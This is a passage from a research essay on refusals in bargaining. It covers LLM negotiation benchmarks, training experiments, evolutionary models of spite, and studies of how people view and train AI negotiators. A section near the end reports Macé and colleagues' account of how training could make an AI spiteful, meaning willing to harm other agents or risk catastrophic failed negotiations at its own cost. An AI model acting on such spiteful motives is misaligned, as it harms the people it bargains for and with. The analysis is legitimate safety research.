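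A researcher has to compare an offer with the recipient's continuation value to identify a costly refusal in a longer negotiation. The continuation value is what the recipient could expect to get by refusing and continuing to bargain, and it is hard to estimate when it depends on information the other side is hiding. A disadvantageous counteroffer is easier to identify because the researcher needs to know only the offer a player refused, the offer she made next and the cost of the delay.

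### The first benchmarks

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, the 2024 paper that added a third turn to the ultimatum game, introduced NegotiationArena, a platform for testing models in several kinds of negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues summarise the paper's main lesson as limited strategic diversity, meaning that models negotiate in similar ways whatever the setting.

GLEE, a benchmark of economic games played in natural language, also appeared in 2024. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, used GLEE's records of 80,100 games between 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. In one family of games, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a sum, as in Rubinstein's model. Some versions end after 12 rounds and others have no fixed limit. The agents may or may not know each other's discount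 factors.

If the agents agree in round *t* and the first gets a share *p*, GLEE's measure of efficiency is

δ₁ᵗ⁻¹*p* + δ₂ᵗ⁻¹(1 − *p*)

An impasse has an efficiency of zero. When the discount factors differ, efficiency depends on how the money is split as well as how long the agents take to agree. With δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.5, an even split in the second round has an efficiency of 0.70, while an 80:20 split favouring the more patient player has an efficiency of 0.82.

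GLEE also measures fairness, but it scores failed deals inconsistently. When agents divide a sum, an 80:20 split scores 0.64 and an impasse scores 0, the same as if one player had taken everything. A responder who refuses an 80:20 split because it is unfair therefore lowers the score if no deal follows. When a buyer and a seller fail to trade, the score is a perfect 1. Under inequity aversion, the two outcomes would be equivalent, since neither side gains anything in either.

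Shapira and colleagues studied how the release of a new model changes which models people choose to bargain for them and which market rules a regulator prefers. They don't report how often agents failed to agree, refused offers above their continuation value or made disadvantageous counteroffers. But one of their examples gives a rough idea of which pairs of models lost money. When Llama 3.3 70B bargained with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average payoffs were 0.49 and 0.50, so almost nothing was lost. When Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced Llama under the same rules, the payoffs were 0.51 and 0.40, so about 9% of the sum was lost.

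Delay must account for at least six or seven points of that 9%. The average fairness score for Gemini and Claude was 0.976, and an impasse scores 0, so at most 2.4% of their games can have ended in impasse. The delay may have been rational, because the agents in this version didn't know each other's discount factors and could learn about them only by bargaining.

### Supply contracts and an equilibrium baseline

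*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) used a stricter baseline that allows for private information. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the seller thinks the two are equally likely. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Each agent's prompt gives both sides' discount factors.

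The baseline is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to games with private information. Each side makes its best choice given its beliefs, which must fit what the other side has done. If the buyer moves first, its offer reveals the level of demand, and the seller accepts. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Negotiations last 1.25 rounds on average, so even in this baseline one in four includes a refusal.

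The main experiment had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiate with copies of themselves, in 2,160 negotiations altogether. Liang and Xu grouped the models into three tiers:

| Tier | Reached a deal | Average rounds | Surplus captured, ignoring delay | Surplus captured after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium baseline | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |
| Top (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
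| Middle (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Bottom (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

Only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations ended without a deal. Top-tier models from different companies reached a deal in all 1,440 of their negotiations with one another. In one of the two-round games that people played in Oslo and Copenhagen, 26 of 250 negotiations ended without a deal. But the models had ten rounds to reach a deal, and until that limit they could only accept an offer or keep negotiating.

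Before discounting, the models lost 4.6% of the surplus. Liang and Xu attribute 2.9 percentage points to poor terms, such as an inefficient quantity, 1.1 points to failed deals and 0.6 points to deals in which one side lost money. Discounting for delay removes another 29 points, over six times as much as everything else combined. But a round between two language models takes seconds, and the discount factor is only a number in the prompt. Liang and Xu regard the discounted figures as a stress test. The loss would be real if, for example, a manager had to review each offer before the next round.

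### Whether the extra refusals were costly

An average of 2.98 rounds means about two refusals per negotiation, compared with 0.25 in equilibrium. Some of these refusals were clearly profitable. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5 mini, it held out for 2.46 rounds on average and made a profit of $931. When GPT-5 mini was the seller, it settled after 2.03 rounds and made $680. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting an extra 0.43 rounds costs the seller about 4%, but GPT-5.2's profit was 37% higher. Part of that difference may come from GPT-5 mini being an easier buyer.

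The models also refused less when delay reduced payoffs more. They took 3.39 rounds on average when both discount factors were 0.9, and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. The equilibrium number of rounds is the same in both cases. This shows that the agents took the effect of delay into account, but people also refuse fewer low offers when they lose more by refusing, whatever their motive.

Liang and Xu's breakdown of the losses doesn't separate costly refusals from hard bargaining or count disadvantageous counteroffers. The rules of their game would make some costly refusals easy to find. When demand is high, the best possible contract is worth about $2,160 to the two sides combined. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 that refuses an offer worth $900 needs more than $2,250 in the next round to come out ahead. Any contract that gave the buyer that much would lose the seller money, so the refusal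 is costly whatever the buyer expects the seller to do.

Older and smaller models more often made the opposite mistake of accepting a bad deal. In 138 negotiations, nearly six times the number that failed, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money on average, although it was instructed to reject such offers. This happened in 36% of GPT-4o mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with 0.0% for the top tier. These deals hardly affect the efficiency figure because most of what one side loses goes to the other, but the company whose agent accepts one would be better off with no deal.

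The models' deals were also more equal than the equilibrium predicts. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71%, compared with a predicted 91%. The buyer's share differed by about 31 points between the two cases, while the equilibrium share differed by 78. In the Ochs and Roth games, people's opening offers changed by only three to six points when the equilibrium offer changed by 44. Language models seem to give more weight to bargaining strength than people do, though the comparison is loose because the models' figures are final shares and the people's are opening offers.

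### Buying and selling with hidden limits

Bergemann and colleagues tested agents that could walk away. A buyer and a seller negotiated over products from Craigslist and Amazon for up to ten rounds. Each agent was given only its own price limit (the buyer's maximum or the seller's minimum). Five models (o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) played both roles against one another and themselves, in 15,000 negotiations. In a third of these, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the only rational outcome was no deal.

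Where a profitable deal existed, buyers' average deal rates ranged from 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98.0% for o3. Both models faced the same five sellers and the same 400 products, so Flash missed about 270 of 2,000 possible deals, while o3 missed about 40. Private information can't account for most of that gap, since it was the same for both. Bergemann and colleagues associate Flash's lower rate with more walking away, although Flash also made larger concessions than any other buyer. In the deals it reached, Flash got only 24% of the surplus, compared with 47% for o3.

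An agent could not gain anything by walking away early in this game, because quitting gave it zero. If it stayed and refused every price beyond its limit, it would get at least zero and might receive a better offer, and the delay would not shrink the sum. Quitting in round five is therefore weakly dominated by staying and refusing bad prices, just as refusing a positive offer is weakly dominated in the ultimatum game. But the researchers' prompt advised agents to use their outside option when appropriate and asked for firm exit strategies, so an agent that quit early may simply have been following that advice.

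An agent can still profit from a firm strategy that loses some deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest deal rate of any seller, at 91.7%, but got 72.6% of the surplus from the deals it made. It averaged 66.6% of the surplus across all negotiations where a deal was possible, while GPT-4.1 closed 95.2% of its sales and averaged 54.9%. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with language models and agents built on Bayesian statistics. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that the other players frequently rejected, yet they gained more than the people or the language models.

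Agents also had to refuse when no profitable deal existed. In these negotiations, sellers accepted a price below their minimum at most 2.3% of the time on average, but when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 did so 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%. A seller that almost never refuses would have a high deal rate but lose money on these sales, so researchers can learn little from a deal rate unless they also know whether the deals were worth making.

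### Training a model to refuse more or less

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the first stage, each model learned to imitate records of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. In the second, it negotiated with GPT-4.1 and received rewards for the result. The following table shows how often the larger model, as a seller, reached a deal when a profitable one existed, and how much of the surplus it got from those deals. Each pair of figures gives the result against GPT-4.1 and then against o3-mini:

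| Training stage | Reached a deal | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% / 94.5% | 39.4% / 33.2% |
| After imitation | 49.3% / 41.0% | At most about 68% |
| After rewards | 99.0% / 95.5% | 40.2% / 37.8% |

After the first stage, the model held out for better prices and lost more than half of its sales. Even with a 68% share of the surplus in completed deals, it would have averaged about 34% across all negotiations with GPT-4.1, less than the 38% it averaged before training. The buyers lost more from its refusals than it did. Holding out was profitable for the smaller model. When it sold to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell by about ten percentage points, but its share rose from 32.5% to 60.6%.

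The second stage reversed these changes because of how the researchers calculated the reward. A model earned more for a larger share of the surplus, but it earned nothing for the outcome if it failed to reach a deal or made one at a loss. It therefore had no reason to prefer walking away, and it learned to close deals. When no profitable deal existed and o3-mini was the buyer, the smaller model sold below its minimum price 0.25% of the time after the first stage and 6.5% after the second.

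A short course of training can make a model much more or much less willing to refuse. The 14-billion-parameter seller went from refusing too little to refusing too much and back again. Its refusal rate at each stage reflected the examples and rewards it had just received more than a lasting attitude to fairness.

A model also lost 0.25 of a possible 2.5 reward points if it accepted a deal worse than one it had refused earlier. This penalty is related to disadvantageous counteroffers, but it applies to the deal a model finally accepts, not to the counteroffer it makes after refusing. Bergemann and colleagues do not report in their main results how often models accepted such deals.

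This penalty could encourage costly refusals. Suppose a seller's minimum is $50, the buyer's maximum is $150, and the seller has already refused $80. If the buyer now offers $70, accepting would earn the seller 0.20 points for getting a fifth of the surplus but lose it 0.25 points for inconsistency, a net score of -0.05. Walking away scores zero, so it gives the seller a higher training score even though it costs the seller $20 and the buyer $80. The seller would be penalised for accepting $70 even if refusing $80 had been the mistake. Deal rates of 95% or more suggest that this seldom affected the larger model, but a reward that favoured consistency more strongly could produce agents that refuse reasonable offers out of something like stubbornness.

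### Walking away from a ruthless agent

Researchers at MIT ran a much larger tournament, in which people wrote the agents' instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes about 120,000 negotiations between agents designed by 253 entrants. Liang and Xu give the final totals as 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers, and the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini and negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The lease and the job involved several issues, so agents could increase the total value of a deal by trading concessions.

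Many entrants expected a ruthless agent to win, according to an MIT Sloan article about the competition. One entrant named their agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from negotiations with it, according to MIT Sloan's announcement of the paper.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt's warmth, meaning how friendly and understanding it told the agent to be. Warm agents reached deals more often in all types of negotiation. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more points overall, but fewer when counting only negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they made. An agent that gets a smaller share of each deal can still earn more overall if it reaches more deals. For example, an agent that gets 60% of the surplus in each deal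 but reaches a deal in only 70% of negotiations averages 42% of the surplus, while one that gets 48% and reaches a deal in 95% averages about 46%.

These are correlations between prompts and results. People who wrote warm prompts may also have given better instructions in other ways, and the main analysis accounted only for warmth and dominance. The organisers also judged agents partly on the impression they left on the other side, so entrants had a reason besides making money to make their agents pleasant.

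It isn't clear whether agents lost money by walking away from the ruthless agent. For example, a seller willing to accept $60 for a chair would have given up $10 by refusing $70, but would have been right to walk away if the ruthless agent never offered more than $50. The organisers set the agents' instructions for each scenario, so they could check this by comparing the last offer before each impasse with the limit of the agent that walked away. Vaccaro and colleagues report how often agents of different kinds reached deals, but they don't separate refusals of profitable offers from other failures or count disadvantageous counteroffers.

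Deterrence probably doesn't explain why agents walked away, because each negotiation was a separate simulation and they had no reason to expect a better offer from the same opponent later. Entrants tested their prompts in a practice environment and revised them after a preliminary round, so the person who wrote the ruthless prompt could have learned from such failures, but the agents that walked away did not benefit.

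A simpler explanation is that the agents were following instructions. The organisers told every agent that it could walk away. They also chose GPT-4o mini and its settings because, in pilot tests, it had followed prompts more faithfully than the other OpenAI models they tried. Many entrants came from negotiation courses, where standard advice is to decide in advance when to leave. An agent given that advice would walk away from a ruthless opponent without resenting it. The researchers could test this by giving some agents prompts that don't mention walking away and seeing how often those agents still leave.

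### Deals between colleagues' agents

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 of its employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). Each employee told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and received a budget of $100. The agents then negotiated on Slack without consulting them. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items.

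If each deal covered one item, fewer than 38% of the listed items sold. Many of the unsold items may have attracted no interest, or only buyers who valued them at less than the owner did, so this figure does not measure failed bargaining. Anthropic does not report how many offers the agents refused or how many negotiations broke down, which makes it impossible to estimate from the results how often agents refused offers that would have benefited them.

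The company also ran versions in which some people's agents used the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus users completed about two more deals each, on average, than Haiku users. An item listed by an Opus agent was about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold in Anthropic's experiment, whereas cold agents reached fewer deals in the MIT tournament. The Claude agents may have been less likely to walk away from an aggressive opponent, or their owners' instructions may have been milder than those written by people competing for prizes. Anthropic also had only 69 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

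Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1, unfair to one side, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both close to the midpoint. Yet the same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus was the seller than when Haiku was, and the median price was $12. People with Haiku agents seem not to have noticed their disadvantage. Unfair deals can also average out to a fair rating, because those that favour the buyer offset those that favour the seller. And since participants rated only completed deals, the ratings don't show whether the offers their agents refused were less fair.

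## When a policy of refusing pays, and what people want from AI negotiators

The agents in the MIT tournament could not improve later offers by walking away. In most real markets, people hear how others bargain, so a responder who turns down a low offer may earn the money back later.

### The price of deterrence

Suppose proposers offer 40% of the sum to a responder who they know refuses anything less, and 10% to everyone else. A responder who refuses anything under 40% gets 40% from the share *q* of proposers who know her policy and nothing from the rest, or 40*q*% on average. A responder who accepts everything gets 10%, so refusing pays if *q* is more than one quarter.

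At *q* = 0.5 she earns 20%, twice the 10% she would get by accepting everything. But half of her negotiations fail, so half the total surplus is lost. Half of the proposers keep 60% and the other half get nothing, so they average 30%, which is 60 points less than they would have kept from a responder who accepts everything.

The waste shrinks as more proposers learn about her policy. If all of them know it, they all offer 40%, she never has to refuse, and no surplus is lost. If only a quarter know it, she earns exactly what she would have earned by accepting every offer, and three quarters of the surplus is lost.

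A responder with no reputation also has to give up earnings to build one. If she has to refuse three offers before proposers hear about her, she earns nothing from the first three negotiations and 40% from each one after that. She breaks even after the fourth negotiation and is ahead from the fifth.

Even then, she has a reason to cheat. At *q* = 0.5 she could earn 25% instead of 20% by secretly accepting 10% from the proposers who don't know about her policy. The policy works only if accepting a low offer would damage her reputation, or if something about her makes her refuse even when nobody would find out.

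### Reputation and learning

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game*, studied reputation using an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. They found that fairness evolves if proposers can get some information about which deals a responder has accepted before. Responders then have a reason to reject low offers, since accepting one may lead to more of them.

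Without that information, outcomes are usually much less fair. In *Reward and punishment* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001), neither punishing nor rewarding others leads to prosocial behaviour unless players have reputations, and the ultimatum game is a special case of this result. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023) uses a model in which each player has an offer and a minimum acceptable offer, and tends to copy players who earn more. According to the paper, such models often end with players offering nothing and accepting anything.

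A simplified version of the earlier example shows why. Suppose proposers offer either 40% or 10% and know nothing about individual responders. As before, the higher offer earns a proposer more only if more than a third of responders refuse the lower one. A responder can only lose by refusing 10%, so if responders copy whoever earns more, refusing should gradually die out.

But refusing low offers may die out very slowly. If 99% of proposers offer 40% and the rest offer 10%, a responder who refuses 10% loses only 0.1% of the sum per game on average, which is too little for her to learn much from. If more than a third of responders refuse 10% at the start, proposers may all learn to offer 40% before the responders learn to accept 10%.

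Gale, Binmore and Samuelson examined this possibility in *Learning to Be Imperfect* (1995). They added constant random disturbances to the learning process and argued that responders are likely to behave more randomly than proposers. Under those conditions, learning readily leads to Nash equilibria that aren't subgame-perfect, such as one where proposers make substantial offers because they would lose money by offering less. The Slovak experiment fits this account fairly well, since proposers changed their behaviour over ten rounds while responders mostly didn't.

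*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that players who use Q-learning reach fairer splits than players who imitate others. In Q-learning, a player keeps an estimate of how much each action will earn in the long run. A responder who remembers the past and values future rewards can learn to refuse a low offer now, because refusing forces proposers to raise their offers later. An AI agent could therefore learn from its own earnings to refuse low offers, without preferring fairness or copying people.

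*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) adds AI agents with fixed behaviour to a population of people who learn from one another. Some agents are generous proposers, and others are strict responders. The strict responders are much more effective at making the whole population fair.

The two-offer example suggests a reason. If AI agents that always refuse 10% make up more than a third of responders, human proposers earn more by offering 40%, whatever the human responders do. Generous AI proposers don't change what human proposers earn, because that depends only on the responders they meet. With generous AI proposers, human responders receive fewer low offers and so lose less money by refusing them, but refusing never becomes profitable.

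### How spite can produce fair offers

In these models, people become fair because unfairness no longer benefits them. Forber and Smead showed that spite can have a similar effect under negative assortment, where players meet others who use a different strategy more often than they would by chance.

The table shows the four strategies that are possible when a proposer can offer either 10 or 40 points out of 100. Each pair plays twice, so that each player proposes once, and all four strategies are equally common.

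| Type | Offers | Accepts 10? | Average score if it meets all types equally | Average score if it never meets its own type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 10 | Yes | 70 | 60 |
| Spiteful | 10 | No | 65 | 87 |
| Fair | 40 | No | 80 | 73 |
| Easy rider | 40 | Yes | 85 | 80 |

Spiteful players do worst when everyone meets everyone, largely because two of them refuse each other's offers and both score zero, but they do best if they never meet each other. They do especially well against rational players, scoring 90 to the rational player's 10, because rational players accept low offers but have their own offers refused.

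Live Science's *Fairness May Have Roots in Spite, Study Finds* reports that spiteful players in the simulation drove out the rational ones and took advantage of the fair ones. Only the easy riders survived alongside them. Easy riders make fair offers, so spiteful players don't punish them, and they accept whatever spiteful players offer. In the example, an easy rider scores 70 against a spiteful player, and a fair player 60.

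Forber suggested that fairness may have arisen as a way to cope with antisocial individuals rather than to solve problems of cooperation. But the surviving easy riders make fair offers while being willing to accept 10 points from anyone, so only the spiteful players enforce fair offers in this model.

Biologists disagree about which harmful behaviour counts as spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that true spite can evolve only if individuals direct harm at those less closely related to them. They found that in earlier models where individuals harmed others indiscriminately, the individual doing the harm benefited directly, so the behaviour was selfish. By that standard, refusing a 10% offer is also selfish if the refusal later earns the responder 40%.

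A responder might still refuse because she wants the proposer to lose. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes evolutionary spite, which lowers the actor's own fitness but helps relatives, from psychological spite. A desire to see stingy proposers lose money could be both psychologically spiteful and profitable. A responder with that desire isn't tempted to accept 10% in secret, because she would rather see the proposer get nothing.

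### Four ways training could make an AI spiteful

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, consider how an AI system might develop such a desire. They call an agent spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Their definition covers a general wish to harm others, hostility to a particular group, and vengefulness towards those who seem to have done wrong. It therefore includes some behaviour that economists would call negative reciprocity, but excludes punishment used only to deter.

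Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce spite. In the first, spite works as a commitment device. If other agents believe that a model will accept large losses to hurt them, they may give in to its demands, and training will then favour spiteful models. As in the deterrence example, this works only if the other agents know that the model is spiteful. Macé and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, in which evolution doesn't favour preferences about other people's outcomes if nobody can observe those preferences.

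Training can also reward agents directly for harming a rival. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, lowering a rival's score helps an agent as much as raising its own, even if the rival doesn't change its behaviour in response. A responder that accepts 10 points out of 100 finishes 80 points behind the proposer. Refusing leaves both with nothing, so a developer who compares their scores would favour a responder that refuses.

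In the third case, a model learns spite from people. If it learns by imitating someone who often retaliates even when doing so leaves them worse off, a spiteful goal may be the simplest way for it to reproduce that behavior.

Fourth, a model may learn something useful and apply it too widely. For example, agents in training may all cooperate because each would punish any defection forever. Since nobody defects, the agents never carry out the punishment, and training never corrects it for being too harsh. Similarly, an agent in the learning example loses almost nothing by refusing low offers, because hardly anyone makes such offers. A model could leave training with a very harsh policy that nobody had seen in use.

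People may have overgeneralised in this way themselves. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review of research on revenge, which reports that people cite deterrence as a reason for taking revenge, but focus more on matching the original offence than on preventing future ones. They also take revenge on people they know they won't meet again.

### Why spite makes failed deals more likely

Macé and colleagues argue that spite can make conflict more attractive in two ways. A spiteful agent values the other side's loss, so it suffers less from a conflict that destroys both sides' resources. It also gains more from winning, because the other side ends up with less.

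The simple spite model from the 1990s can show both effects. Suppose a bargainer can take a guaranteed 50 points out of 100, or demand 70 and get nothing if the other side refuses. A self-interested bargainer who demands 70 could gain 20 points or lose 50, so she does it only if she thinks the chance of acceptance is above 71%.

A spiteful bargainer who values each point the other side loses at half a point gets a utility of 25 from the even split and 55 from the 70:30 split. She gains 30 if her demand for 70 is accepted and loses 25 if it is refused, so she makes the demand when the chance of acceptance is above about 45%. If the chance is 60%, the self-interested bargainer settles for half, while the spiteful one accepts a 40% risk of impasse.

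Macé and colleagues are mainly concerned with future AI systems powerful enough for a failed negotiation to be catastrophic. They focus on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them, so they may last longer than other features of an agent's behaviour. If developers failed to give an AI the goals they intended, making it less spiteful might still prevent some of the worst outcomes.

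It isn't clear that they could do this. A model's final goals might develop from motives it acquires early in training. Developers would then have to influence those motives and predict which would last. Or the goals might depend mostly on what the whole training process rewards and on which solutions are easiest for neural networks to learn. In that case, a reward that never encourages harm could help even if it had other faults. Macé and colleagues are not confident that either approach would work on a system with the wrong goals, but they think some of the measures would take little enough effort to be worth pursuing.

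### Changes to training

Their proposals follow from the four mechanisms. Developers could judge agents by their own scores instead of by whether they beat others, reward them partly for benefiting others, and search for situations that provoke needless conflict and penalise it. They could also replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. If a model learns by imitating people, developers could tell those people how to behave towards other players or filter out the spiteful examples.

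Another proposal, from Macé and colleagues, is to remove games like Chicken from training because they can favour spiteful agents. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The more likely one driver is to go straight, the less the other gains by doing so too. An opponent who expects a spiteful agent to drive on regardless will therefore swerve.

These measures could go too far, since people will sometimes want an AI agent to punish bad behaviour or risk a conflict. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that developers need a way to tell such cases from spite, and that nobody has developed good tests. A refusal rate can't serve as a test, because an agent that rejects low offers to get better ones later may refuse as often as a spiteful agent. To tell them apart, a tester could make a low offer in private and assure the agent that nobody will learn its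 answer. An agent that rejects low offers only to get better ones later should then accept, provided it believes the assurance.

### Whether milder agents would get worse offers

The main objection to reducing an AI's spite is that competitors may offer it less if they think it is less willing to hurt them at its own expense.

Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small. Competitors may not know what determines an agent's preferences, or they may have already committed to a bargaining strategy they can't change. Reducing spite would also matter most if an AI turned out to have the wrong goals, and its developers would then have little reason to mind if it got worse deals. They conclude that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than harm.

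The argument about information is in some tension with the idea that spite works as a commitment device. If opponents can't tell how spiteful an agent is, the agent loses little by becoming milder, but it also gained little from being spiteful. Both claims could still be true if agents come to know each other well during training and then face strangers when people start using them.

The reply is less convincing for commercial negotiators. A company that uses an AI to buy supplies does mind getting worse deals. Its suppliers may also find out a lot about the AI, because they can often buy access to the same model and bargain with it thousands of times. In the deterrence example, that knowledge would bring *q* close to 1.

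This knowledge is especially dangerous for an agent that accepts anything, as GPT-5 mini nearly did when Araujo and Uhlig asked for its minimum. Suppose proposers offer 1% if they know that a responder accepts everything, and still offer 10% if they don't. If half of proposers know (*q* = 0.5), that responder earns 5.5% on average, while one who refuses anything under 40% earns 20%. If all of them know, the first earns 1% and the second earns 40%. Refusing now earns more than accepting everything once *q* exceeds about 20%, instead of 25%.

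But an agent can protect itself without being spiteful and without refusing every low offer. In the example, a proposer who knows the policy will offer 40% as long as that earns him more than offering 10%. He keeps 60% if he offers 40%, and 90% if he offers 10% and the responder accepts, so she only has to refuse the 10% offer slightly more than a third of the time. If she refuses it 35% of the time, it earns him 58.5% on average.

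When half of the proposers know about this milder policy, only 17.5% of negotiations fail, compared with 50% if she refuses every low offer. She also earns more, about 23% of the sum instead of 20%, because she accepts most of the 10% offers she receives.

But proposers can't easily learn the probability that a responder will accept a low offer. A proposer who sees a responder accept two low offers in a row can't tell whether she accepts them 65% of the time or always. A company could solve this by publishing its agent's policy or by letting others test the agent as often as they like. It would also have to make sure that the agent refused when the policy required it, even though accepting would earn more at that moment.

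### What people think of machines that refuse

People may object if a machine refuses an offer on their behalf to enforce a fair split and leaves them with nothing. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) tested this with 1,505 Americans. Each participant read about an ultimatum game and rated how socially appropriate it would be to refuse each possible offer, from 0 to 10 out of 10. Participants could earn a bonus for picking the answer that most others in their group gave, so the ratings measure what people think the accepted norm is, not what they would do themselves.

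One group judged games between two people. Another judged a language model that responded on a person's behalf, and a third judged people who responded to an offer from a language model. The scale ran from −1, for very inappropriate, to 1. The table shows how the ratings differed from those for games between two people:

| Offer out of 10 | A language model refuses a person's offer | A person refuses a language model's offer |
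|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| 2 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 10 | −0.01 | 0.17 |

Overall, participants rated refusals by language models about the same as refusals by people. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected participants to think a machine has less right to refuse, and they conclude that people don't object to machines enforcing fairness. The evidence doesn't rule out a slight objection. Ratings for language models were 0.06 to 0.11 lower at each of the four lowest offers, where refusal matters most. None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for testing eleven offers, but the experiment may have been too small to detect differences of this size.

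People thought it more acceptable to refuse a generous offer when a language model made it. The difference was statistically significant for offers of 6 or more, but not for low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a machine that gives away most of the money is being unfair to the person it represents. This matters for models like Mistral 7B and the smaller Llama, which offered over 60% on average in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment. But refusing doesn't help that person, who loses the remaining 2 if the responder refuses an offer of 8 out of 10. Some participants may instead have distrusted an offer that seemed too good.

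In a companion experiment, 1,153 people in Britain judged splits of £10 in a dictator game. They rated an even split as the most appropriate choice for both people and language models. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits lower when a language model made them on someone's behalf. The even split was one of the eight, and its rating was 0.20 lower. Since the recipient gets £5 either way, this suggests that people dislike leaving the decision to a machine, as well as stingy splits by machines.

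Studies disagree on how people respond when a machine makes them a low offer. In the 2003 brain-imaging study, people refused low offers from computers less often than low offers from people. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks that found the reverse for AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, a 2025 study by Dvorak and colleagues, people more often made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. This held in all five games tested, including the ultimatum game.

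These studies differ in what participants believed about the machine. When a language model bargains for a person, that person gets the money it wins, whereas refusing the computer's offer in the 2003 study cost nobody else anything. Attitudes to machines may also have changed in twenty years.

### What people teach an AI by refusing

People also influence how AI agents bargain by giving them examples to learn from. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied whether people behave differently when they know this. In the first of two experiments, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

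Those participants refused more offers of $3 or less than the others did. They could have been acting out of self-interest, since an AI that learned to make fair offers would pay them more later. The second experiment, with over 300 people, therefore included a group who were training an AI that only other people would meet. That group refused unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups refused more than people who weren't training an AI. Refusal rates didn't differ reliably between offers from a person and offers from an AI.

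Refusing unfair offers cost participants little in these experiments. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. The people training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, to remind them that the AI was learning from them. They may have refused more often partly because they felt watched.

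*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same general result. People who had trained an AI continued to refuse unfair offers more often when they played again, even though the researchers had told them that no AI would learn from their answers this time.

The researchers describe this as a habit, so a deliberate attempt to teach fairness is less likely to be the whole explanation. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) reports that Kool, one of the researchers, said participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all. The experiment may just have brought out a tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair.

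A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), provides a better test of whether people train an AI strategically. In the earlier experiments the AI was learning to make offers, so refusing a low one might teach it to be more generous. Here it was learning to respond to offers. Some participants would later make offers to the AI they had trained, so they stood to gain by teaching it to accept anything. Accepting low offers would have earned them more in both sessions, but they still refused unfair ones. Treiman and colleagues concluded that they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

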